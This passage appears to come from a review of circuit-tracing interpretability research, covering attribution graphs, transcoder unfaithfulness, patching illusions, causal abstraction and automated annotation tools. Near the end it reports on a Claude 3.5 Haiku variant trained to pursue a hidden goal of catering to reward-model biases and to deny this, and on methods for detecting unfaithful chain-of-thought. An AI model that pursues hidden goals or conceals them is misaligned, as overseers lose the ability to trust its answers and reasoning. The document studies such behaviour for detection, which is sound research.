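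Lindsey and colleagues include this study among several replications in their August 2025 joint report. Overall, they found that the graphs were generally sensible but had missing pieces and parts that nobody could interpret. One of the clearer successes came from testing Llama 3.2 1B on ambiguous openings such as "Because the suspect changed the file". The sentence could continue with "he was arrested" if "the file" belongs to the first clause, or with "was discarded" if it starts the second. The graphs contained features that mark the end of a clause, and intervening on them changed how the model continued.

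The joint report is less specific about its failures. In many cases, error nodes made up so much of the graph that the researchers could not trace the important circuit. The report also describes graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model added 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

### How often a graph gives insight

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are the successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does on each prompt. The estimate depends on their choice of prompts and their own judgement of what counts as insight, so it doesn't mean researchers can explain a quarter of Haiku's behaviour.

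Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in at least one context. Choosing which cases to report does little to weaken such a claim. If the swap to California produces "Sacramento", that result holds no matter how many other prompts the researchers discarded. They also tried to choose each case before running the interventions, which reduces the risk that they kept a case because its tests had worked.

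How cases were selected matters much more for general claims, such as that Haiku usually plans its rhymes or reasons in steps. The tools work best when the answer depends on features that the transcoder captures rather than on where the model attends, so the published cases probably overrepresent such mechanisms. Estimating how common a mechanism is requires choosing a set of prompts in advance and counting the failures. Few of the Haiku results include such a count. The rhyme study comes closest, with planned words in about half of the poems and successful injections in 70% of cases.

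## Can a circuit pass its tests and still be wrong?

Two programs can sort a list by different methods and always give the same result. Similarly, a transcoder can predict an MLP block's output by a different method from the block's own, because training only rewards it for predicting that output accurately from a few active features. When this happens, the transcoder lacks mechanistic faithfulness, and a graph of its features will contain steps that the model doesn't take. The clearest examples come from small networks whose mechanism researchers know in advance.

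### A transcoder that memorises an input

At Anthropic, Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a network that replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. It has two neurons for each number:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

When each input number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1, a transcoder trained on this network recovered the neurons almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises $p$ and outputs $p$:

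$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The network has nothing like this feature. The transcoder learned it because of the sparsity penalty. $p$ activates three features with the network's own method, one for each nonzero number, but only one with the memorised feature. More repetition and a stronger penalty both made such features more likely.

Models probably do memorise some texts, so a feature like this is not always a mistake. To see how it goes wrong here, suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. On $p$ the feature's value is 3 − 2 = 1, so the output is correct. If the first number falls to 0.9, the network's first three outputs are 0.9, 1 and 1, but the memorised feature gives 0.9 for all three.

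Olah's proposed remedy uses this difference. The network's Jacobian (its matrix of derivatives) shows that each output depends only on its own input. With the memorised feature, each of the three outputs depends on all three inputs. Olah therefore added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians, estimated with random vectors $v$ to save computation:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\, \| J_{\text{MLP}}\, v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\, v \|^2$$

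This removed the memorised feature, although the features for the first three numbers were still slightly off. Olah calls the work very preliminary. A transcoder might satisfy the penalty by adding features with large weights that are barely active. In a model with superposition, matching the model's Jacobian perfectly may not be desirable, because that Jacobian would include interference between features.

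### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true if a differs from b and c differs from d. Each input is 1 or −1, and the network takes two steps:

1. Four neurons in the first MLP block compare the pairs. They compute $e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1)$ and $f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$, and in the same way $g$ and $h$ from c and d. If a and b differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1. Otherwise both are 0.
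2. One neuron in the second block computes $i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$. This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features can write to later layers as well as their own, on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the output of both blocks perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of them each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the first block's output and the final answer. The resulting graph leads directly from the inputs to $i$ and leaves out $e$ through $h$, whereas per-layer transcoders found both steps.

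An ordinary steering test would not expose the error. If a researcher suppresses the lookup feature on the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the CLT's graph predicts that $e$, $g$ and $i$ will all fall. They also fall in the original network, because its second block takes $e$ and $g$ as inputs. Setting $e$ alone to zero would expose the error, because $i$ then falls from 1 to 0 in the network, whereas the graph predicts no change. But a researcher who had only the graph would have little reason to try this.

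The sparsity penalty favors this shortcut because it depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one vector. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and one decoder vector of length 1. With the constant $c$ set to 1, its penalty is $\tanh(1) = 0.76$. Adding a second decoder vector of length 1, for a later layer, increases the joint length to $\sqrt{2}$ and the penalty to 0.89. Using a separate feature for the later layer would double the penalty to 1.52. So once an early feature is active, having it also write the results of later steps adds little to the penalty.

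### Signs of skipped steps in language models

Lange and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. In their CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders, which they trained on all layers together for a fair comparison, had similar numbers in every layer. They also compared attribution graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma 2 2B. With a CLT, almost all the positive contribution to the top answer came from features in the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, that contribution grew steadily from layer to layer.

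This evidence is suggestive at best. Researchers designed CLTs to merge repeated features into a single early one, so even a faithful CLT should show some shift towards early layers. The two Gemma dictionaries also came from different groups, which may have trained them differently.

The choice of transcoder can change how a behaviour is explained, as one case study shows. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT software licence and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the per-layer graph, one group of features promotes forms of "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs in lists, which suggests that the model uses general grammar with a small memorised correction. The CLT graph has no similar verb features. Its "sell" features connect mainly to features in the first two layers that identify tokens or are always active, which suggests pure memorisation.

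The verb features seem real. They were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on none of 20 control prompts. Multiplying them by −0.7 changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect in a licence the researchers made up. But nobody knows how the model produces "sell", so the per-layer graph could also contain steps that the model doesn't take.

One commenter on an early online version of the work pointed out that a single-layer network could compute the XOR task, and thought the licence case might show only that this CLT had missed a feature. The researchers replied that the original network does have two steps, and that a CLT should reproduce a model's output and also show how the model solves the task. Their point was that the CLT misses middle-layer features, and they argue that the training objective encourages this.

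Lange and colleagues favour a penalty based on the sum of the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors, rather than the length of the vectors joined together, so that each extra layer adds as much to the penalty as the last. They had not tested this. A commenter who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were spread across layers, and found the penalty harder to tune. This was a single informal trial, and it didn't test whether the CLT still skipped steps. Lange and colleagues also suggest letting each feature write only to the next few layers, which would rule out the longest shortcuts.

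### The subspace illusion

Activation patching avoids some of these problems because it uses the original model. But if a researcher uses training to find the best direction to patch, the result can be misleading in a similar way.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain this with a tiny network that copies a number $x$ to its output. It has three hidden units:

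$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 h_2 + h_3 = x$$

The third unit carries the number. The first also contains it but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero on real inputs but would affect the output if activated.

We now run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in a value from a run on $x = 5$, but only along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the effect we would expect if the direction carried the number, but the patch left $h_3$ unchanged and instead used the information in the disconnected unit $h_1$ to activate the dormant unit $h_2$.

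Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. To find where the model represents which name comes first, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has a chosen effect on the output. They compared an MLP block that seems to contribute very little to this task with the residual stream just after it. The percentages show how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

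| Patch | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching the learned direction in the MLP block has a large effect, but most of it disappears when the disconnected part of the direction is removed. Patching the whole block has the opposite effect. All three patches work in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP block's weights with random ones, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the block has learned.

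### The reply to the illusion argument

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a useful direction will often have a disconnected part because inputs cause variation in directions that later layers ignore.

Their main example is the third unit of the toy network, which carries the number. When they removed the disconnected part of its direction, the patch from 5 into 1 gave an output of only 1.8, so the correct answer would fail the test. The output is this low because the remaining vector is shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 gives an output of 5, but so does rescaling the misleading direction. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling.

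Wu and colleagues point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that roughly halving the logit difference with one direction is a substantial effect, because several components often share a signal.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a more general explanation of such results in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that if a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. So if patching the learned direction reduces the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the whole block increases it by 8%, patching the rest of the block must increase it by about 55%. This fits Makelov and colleagues' alternative description, in which the block contains two opposing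 effects that normally cancel.

Much of the excess arises because the usual DAS training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. In a small Qwen model tested on one set of movie reviews, patching along a learned direction just before the output changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire input. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. A learned direction that has a larger effect than the whole activation is therefore not stronger evidence than one that matches it.

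### Causal abstraction

Behind these disputes is the question of what it means for a model to use a particular algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a precise answer. Let $L$ be the network and $H$ a simpler algorithm. A map $\tau$ translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

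$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

In words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same answer as making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

Researchers mostly use interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it would have on another input. In a network, this is activation patching. Suppose the algorithm for the Dallas question is "find the state, then name its capital". If we replace the state with the one from a prompt about Oakland, the algorithm outputs "Sacramento". The network should do the same when we patch the activations that $\tau$ assigns to the state. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the two outputs match.

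The choice of $\tau$ matters a great deal. Suppose the task is to decide whether "$A_1 = A_2$" and "$A_3 = A_4$" have the same truth value. An obvious algorithm checks each equality and compares the results. Another system stores only whether $A_1 = A_2$, as $D_1$, and the final answer, as $D_2$. It doesn't store whether $A_3 = A_4$, but that equality holds exactly when $D_1$ and $D_2$ agree, so we can define a variable for it as "$D_1$ and $D_2$ agree". Geiger and colleagues show that with this choice of $\tau$, the system matches the obvious algorithm perfectly, including under interventions.

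### Many explanations for one network

Even with simple maps, many explanations can pass the same tests. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine a single value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether circuit explanations are identifiable. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

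They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 valid interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that could implement them. Both algorithms passed every interchange intervention, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the neurons.

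The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise Méloux and colleagues added, so it puts few constraints on an explanation. A language model has far more inputs and tasks to constrain an explanation, but also more parts that could form alternative circuits. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

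### When any algorithm fits any network

The problem becomes extreme if the map can be as complicated as the researcher likes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different internal states in every layer.
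- Every layer has some internal state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each step of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because a complicated enough map can itself compute the algorithm. If an internal state identifies the input, the map can calculate what the algorithm's variable should be. After an interchange, it can select an internal state that leads to the required output.

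Training can also find such maps. On the indirect-object task, Sutter and colleagues perfectly matched an algorithm to Pythia language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task. So high interchange accuracy with a flexible map is not evidence that a model uses the algorithm.

The assumptions are plausible but not certain. For example, some models may be unable to produce every output. Sutter and colleagues also concede that the theorem describes an extreme form of overfitting, since it guarantees that a map exists but not that it will work on new data. One response is to allow only linear maps, as DAS does. In their experiments, the success of linear maps followed the model's own progress during training more closely than the success of nonlinear maps did. But they know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be, and some features may not be linear.

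Linear maps can also be misleading. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but doesn't affect anything later in the model. The model also has a direction that determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the neuron and the direction. Patching this combination from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" then changes "is" to "are", which makes it look as if the model chose the verb's number by gender.

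They call this a parasite feature. The direction that changes the output normally has another use in the model, whereas in the subspace illusion it is dormant. They also trained linear maps that found parasite features in pretrained models, on tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

### Can new inputs separate rival explanations?

Geiger and colleagues argue that researchers should judge such maps by how well they generalise and predict. This standard would rule out many of the bad explanations above. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, its accuracy was low. The gender explanation fails even without an intervention, because the unmodified model writes "is" after both "the man" and "the woman".

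One commenter on Lange and colleagues' XOR network suggested using input values other than 1 and −1, and cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs. In a made-up version of the lookup table, the feature for (1, −1, 1, −1) is $\text{ReLU}((a - b + c - d - 2)/2)$, which equals 1 on that input and 0 on the other 15. On the new input (0.5, −0.5, 1, −1), the feature gives 0.5, while the original network outputs 0.

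However, good performance on new inputs is not enough. Makelov and colleagues tested their misleading MLP direction on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording, and patching it still had an effect. They showed that the direction was misleading by comparing this effect with that of patching the whole block.

Some rival explanations also agree on every input. For example, XOR can be "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". Lange and colleagues made the same point in their reply to the commenter. One model might multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in school, and both could always get the right answer. To tell such explanations apart, a researcher would have to intervene on a step that only one of them contains, as with $e$ in the XOR network. But in Méloux and colleagues' smallest networks, several explanations usually got perfect results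 on interchange interventions.

Méloux and colleagues question whether a unique explanation is always necessary. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Either of two equally successful circuits may be enough for a researcher who only wants to predict or control a model, but the choice between them matters when the question is whether the model calculated an answer or looked it up.

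## How far can circuit tracing be automated, and what is it used for?

To trace a circuit of learned features, researchers first need transcoders trained for the model. Each prompt then needs its own graph, and a person or another model has to work out what the nodes mean. Researchers have automated all three stages to some degree, but the stages take very different amounts of resources.

### What a trace costs

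Training takes the most compute of any stage, but researchers need to do it only once per model. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on one H100 GPU would take about 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 hours for Gemma 2 9B, which is about 18 times as long for a model about four times as large.

Training a CLT takes a lot of computing resources partly because it has so many decoder vectors. *CLT-Forge* describes a CLT with 65,536 features for each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. Its decoders have about 18 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the model. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. Storing the model's activations on the 300 million tokens of training text would have taken about 20 terabytes. Compression reduced this to about 4 terabytes but introduced some error in the stored values.

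Researchers can avoid this stage by using transcoders that others have published, or by tracing neurons, as Arora and colleagues do.

Computing and testing graphs requires far fewer resources, at least for small models and short prompts. Friedman and Song (2026) ran the Gemma 2 2B experiments in *Circuit-Diff* on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. One set of 154,345 patching runs took 10.3 hours, or about a quarter of a second per run.

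Reading a graph is the step that takes the most human time. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) cites an estimate of one to two researcher-hours to annotate one graph fully. In the paper, annotation by a language model cost about 5 cents per graph with 40 to 80 features, and about 60 cents per graph with 585.

Two open-source libraries cover most of the other work. Given a model and its transcoders, circuit-tracer computes the graph, prunes it and runs interventions on the features. *CLT-Forge* adds the earlier steps. It stores activations, splits the training of a CLT across several GPUs, finds the texts that activate each feature most strongly and can use a language model to describe the feature. It then passes the CLT to circuit-tracer and displays the graph in an interface. Users can group features there and intervene on a whole group. Its graphs still treat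 attention patterns as fixed.

### ADAG: grouping neurons by what they do

*ADAG*, a later system from Arora and colleagues, automates the grouping and labelling that researchers have mostly done by hand. It works on a set of related prompts, such as questions about different state capitals:

1. Trace each prompt and keep the neurons that contribute most to the likeliest next tokens.
2. Give each neuron an attribution profile on each prompt. One part lists how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation. The other lists how much the neuron contributed to the logit of each likely answer.
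3. Score how similar each pair of neurons is, and use a clustering algorithm to divide the neurons into supernodes. The researcher chooses the number of clusters.
4. Have a language model write several candidate descriptions of each cluster from its average profile.
5. Give each description to a second model, which has to predict the profile from it. Keep the description whose predictions correlate best with the real profile.

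A final model combines the descriptions of a cluster's inputs and outputs into a short label.

The profiles replace the activating texts and promoted tokens usually used as evidence for a label. That evidence can miss connections over longer distances. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

Two neurons should count as similar only if they respond to the same tokens and also affect the answers in the same way. Write $a$ for the cosine similarity of their input profiles and $c$ for that of their output profiles, with negative values set to zero. The score on one prompt is the harmonic mean:

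$$s = \frac{2ac}{a + c}$$

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", so $a$ is 0.9, but one raises the score for "Austin" and the other lowers it, so the output similarity is −0.5. The harmonic mean is 0, compared with 0.2 for an ordinary average, so the neurons will probably end up in different clusters.

This mostly worked as intended. With 16 clusters, only 0.1% of the pairs within a cluster had opposite effects on every answer, compared with 14.4% for a standard algorithm (k-means) applied directly to the profiles. But the clusters were not clearly separated. Their silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly distinct groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64.

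The researchers tested the descriptions on eight groups of neurons that people had assembled for the question about Dallas. An expert and the language model described the same groups from the same evidence. For inputs, predictions from the expert's and the model's descriptions correlated about equally well with the real profiles (0.78 for the expert and 0.77 for the model). For outputs, the model did better (0.81 against the expert's 0.65). But the model had an advantage, because its score is the best of 20 attempts, chosen by the same measure.

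The system found clusters that resemble the earlier hand-made groups when it was run from start to finish on the capitals questions. Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the cluster "Dallas Texas" to zero reduced this to 52.7%, and setting "capital city first token" to zero changed the top answer to "Texas". Setting most other clusters to zero one at a time had little effect.

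### Steering a harmful answer

The researchers also applied the system to a prompt in which an impatient user has five pills left and can't remember which to take next. Llama sometimes recommends taking all five. Earlier work had found that small changes in wording made the rate of harmful answers vary from 0 to 88.5%. The researchers traced these variants, divided the neurons into 20 clusters, and then steered one cluster at a time on the original prompt. Without steering, 28% of the answers were harmful.

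| Cluster label | Neurons | Harmful answers, cluster set to zero | Harmful answers, cluster doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The first two clusters behaved as the analysis suggested. One responds to the word "pills" and makes a safe answer more likely. The other responds to "ridiculous", from the user's complaint about earlier advice, and makes a harmful answer more likely. Setting the first cluster to zero also raised the share of incoherent answers from 5% to 21%, so some of the effect of this intervention may come from general damage to the model.

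Two other clusters had the opposite effect to what their labels suggest. Zeroing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers, when the label implies it should make them more common. Zeroing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the harmful answers. Correlation was misleading too, because across the prompt variants the "deflection" cluster had contributed more when harmful answers were rarer, and only steering revealed the problem.

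### Asking a language model to do the grouping

Patel and colleagues tried a much simpler method. For each transcoder feature, they gave GPT-5 mini five texts that activated the feature and the tokens it promoted, and asked for a short description. The same model then used the descriptions to sort the features into supernodes, starting with the 50 most influential features. In a final pass, it merged duplicates and dropped irrelevant groups. They did not give the model the graph's edges or any feature's layer or token position.

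Patel and colleagues compared the results with human work on 15 graphs of Gemma 2 2B that people had already annotated. They described each supernode in the same way, whoever had made it, and gave a language model two tests. In one, the model had to pick which of ten features belonged to the supernode. In the other, it had to pick which five of ten texts activated the supernode's features.

| Supernodes made by | Picking the feature | Finding the texts |
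|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The first test favours GPT-5 mini because it uses a list of feature descriptions, and GPT-5 mini formed its groups from such descriptions. The second test, which uses real text, shows no difference. Neither test measures whether GPT-5 mini and the people made the same groups, or whether the groups explain the answer. A person may group two features because they feed the same later node, even if their descriptions have little in common.

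Patel and colleagues also wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. GPT-5 mini produced a supernode for the right state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, it missed relevant features that were in the graph, and in the third, the pruned graph contained none. Doubling the activations of the supernodes it found made the correct answer more likely, and setting them to zero made it less likely.

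This task suits the method because a state's name is easy to recognise in a list of descriptions. The instructions to GPT-5 mini also used places as examples, such as preferring "say California" to "say a place". On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the known structure, which depends on distinctions such as "ends in 6" and "near 36". These are easy to lose in a short description of five texts.

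Automated annotation lets researchers search for interesting graphs without choosing a behaviour first. Patel and colleagues used a model to annotate graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, which would have taken a person 1,000 hours or more. A second model rated them, and the researchers read the top ten and found two interesting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active, although the text had not mentioned water, and Gemma went on to name the Flathead River. Patel and colleagues suggest that Gemma was planning ahead, but the features could also be active because "North Fork" is a common name for a river. An intervention would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

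### A model with a hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues also used attribution graphs to study a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden goal. The model was first trained on synthetic documents about invented biases in reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. According to these documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate and poems that refer to themselves. The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which the assistant catered to some of these biases. The resulting model catered to the biases in many situations, including biases it had only read about, and did not admit this when asked.

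The researchers adapted their CLT to this model and found features for biases in reward models. These features were active in conversations with the assistant even when the topic was unrelated to training. In the graph for a poem, the bias features helped activate features for self-reference, and the model ended the poem with a verse about the poem itself. The researchers tested this circuit by intervention and found that suppressing the bias features removed the behaviour.

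The graph showed how the goal affected a particular answer, but the researchers did not need it to discover the goal. In an earlier experiment with a similar model, teams who didn't know the goal had uncovered it, partly by looking at which sparse autoencoder (SAE) features were active. The researchers who used the graph also knew what they were looking for, and a goal that developed by accident might not have such recognisable features.

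Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe related work at OpenAI in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. Their team had previously compared a model before and after problematic fine-tuning and selected the SAE features whose activations changed most. But a feature's activation can change without affecting the model's answer, which is a reason to use attribution instead.

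### Locating a fact by editing it

Friedman and Song looked for the features that carry a particular fact by changing the fact and comparing the graphs. For the location of the Eiffel Tower, their method works as follows:

1. Edit the model's weights so that it places the tower in Rome. They used MEMIT, an existing method for changing individual facts.
2. Make a graph for the original model and another for the edited one, using the same CLT.
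3. Treat features that disappear as candidates for "Paris" and features that appear as candidates for "Rome".
4. Discard features whose activations changed no more than is typical on prompts about other subjects, which the edit should not affect.
5. Rank the rest by how much their influence on the answer changed.

The fourth step is essential. Over 500 edits, it reduced the share of features counted as new in the edited model's graph from 94% to 14%.

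Several of the top features for the Eiffel Tower concerned more than the names of the cities. Features for Roman legions and for Romulus and Remus appeared, and one for the French Revolution disappeared. Other features turned up in about a dozen unrelated edits and had no clear meaning, so they probably reflect the editing method rather than any fact.

Friedman and Song tested the features by patching them in the original model on 24 edits. They compared the top 5% of their ranking with the same number of features chosen by influence alone. Their features raised the new answer's score more, by about 10 compared with 5.9. The two sets lowered the old answer's score by similar amounts (42.4 and 41.3), but with the fourth step included, influence alone did better (35.3 compared with 24.8). The influence ranking for the old answer requires only the original model's graph, so a researcher who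 wants to know why a model gives its current answer gains little from the edit.

The edit also makes the CLT less accurate. On prompts about the edited fact, the graph replacement score typically fell by about 0.3. Friedman and Song trained the CLT further on the edited model, but the score did not recover.

### Detecting unfaithful reasoning

A model's written reasoning can differ from the computation that produced its answer, as in Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tried to detect such cases automatically in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each sentence of the reasoning, they selected a few important tokens and traced a small graph. They used a neural network to compress each graph into a vector, then compared the sequence of these vectors with a second sequence,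 made from the model's average activations on each sentence. The detector classified the reasoning as unfaithful if the distance between the two sequences was above a threshold.

The detector's F1 score ranged from 60.8 to 79.7 across four sets of questions. F1 combines the share of unfaithful cases the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The detector beat the best rival on each set by 1.4 to 4.2 points. On logic questions, that rival was a language model that judged only the written text and scored 59.4. To get this small improvement, a user would need transcoders, access to the model's internals and a trained detector.

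Shen and colleagues used the circuits only as input to a classifier and did not test them by intervention. Training pushed the distance up for reasoning that people had labelled unfaithful and down for the rest, so a large distance is not direct evidence that the model computed its answer in some other way. They also did not compare their method with a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, which would show whether the graphs add any information.

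Selecting which tokens to trace does make circuit tracing more practical. It cut peak memory use by about half compared with CRV, an earlier method that traces every token and ran out of memory on two of the four sets.

### Predicting whether code is correct

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeCircuit*, asked whether the shape of a graph reveals a programming error. They had a version of Gemma 2 2B write short programs and made a graph for each line of code. They summarised each graph with statistics such as the number of active features, the density of connections and the share of influence from error nodes. Using labels from GPT-4o, they trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the line was correct.

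The table gives the probability, in percent, that each method ranks a randomly chosen wrong line as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would score 50.

| Language | Classifier on graph statistics | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 79.9 | 51.4 |
| Java | 68.1 | 57.5 |
| C++ | 72.2 | 59.1 |

He and colleagues compared their method with weak baselines, which were scores computed from the model's confidence or from changes in its activations. None of these baselines had been trained on labelled lines of code. The comparison left out an earlier method by Bui and colleagues that used a model's internal representations to assess code. It also left out a classifier that used only each line's length and position in the program, both of which could affect the size of the graph.

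The classifier is also far from replacing software tests. To catch 95% of wrong Python lines, it would have to flag 78% of the correct ones. A classifier trained on Java scored only 55.4 on Python, so most of what it learned seems specific to Java. He and colleagues, however, describe the signals as shared across languages.

He et al. reported an intervention on one program. Gemma had written a binary search with `high = mid`, which can make the loop run forever. After they set one feature to zero, Gemma wrote `high = mid - 1` and completed the program correctly. This shows that the feature affected that line, but it does not test the classifier, which relied only on statistics about the whole graph and not on the meaning of any feature.
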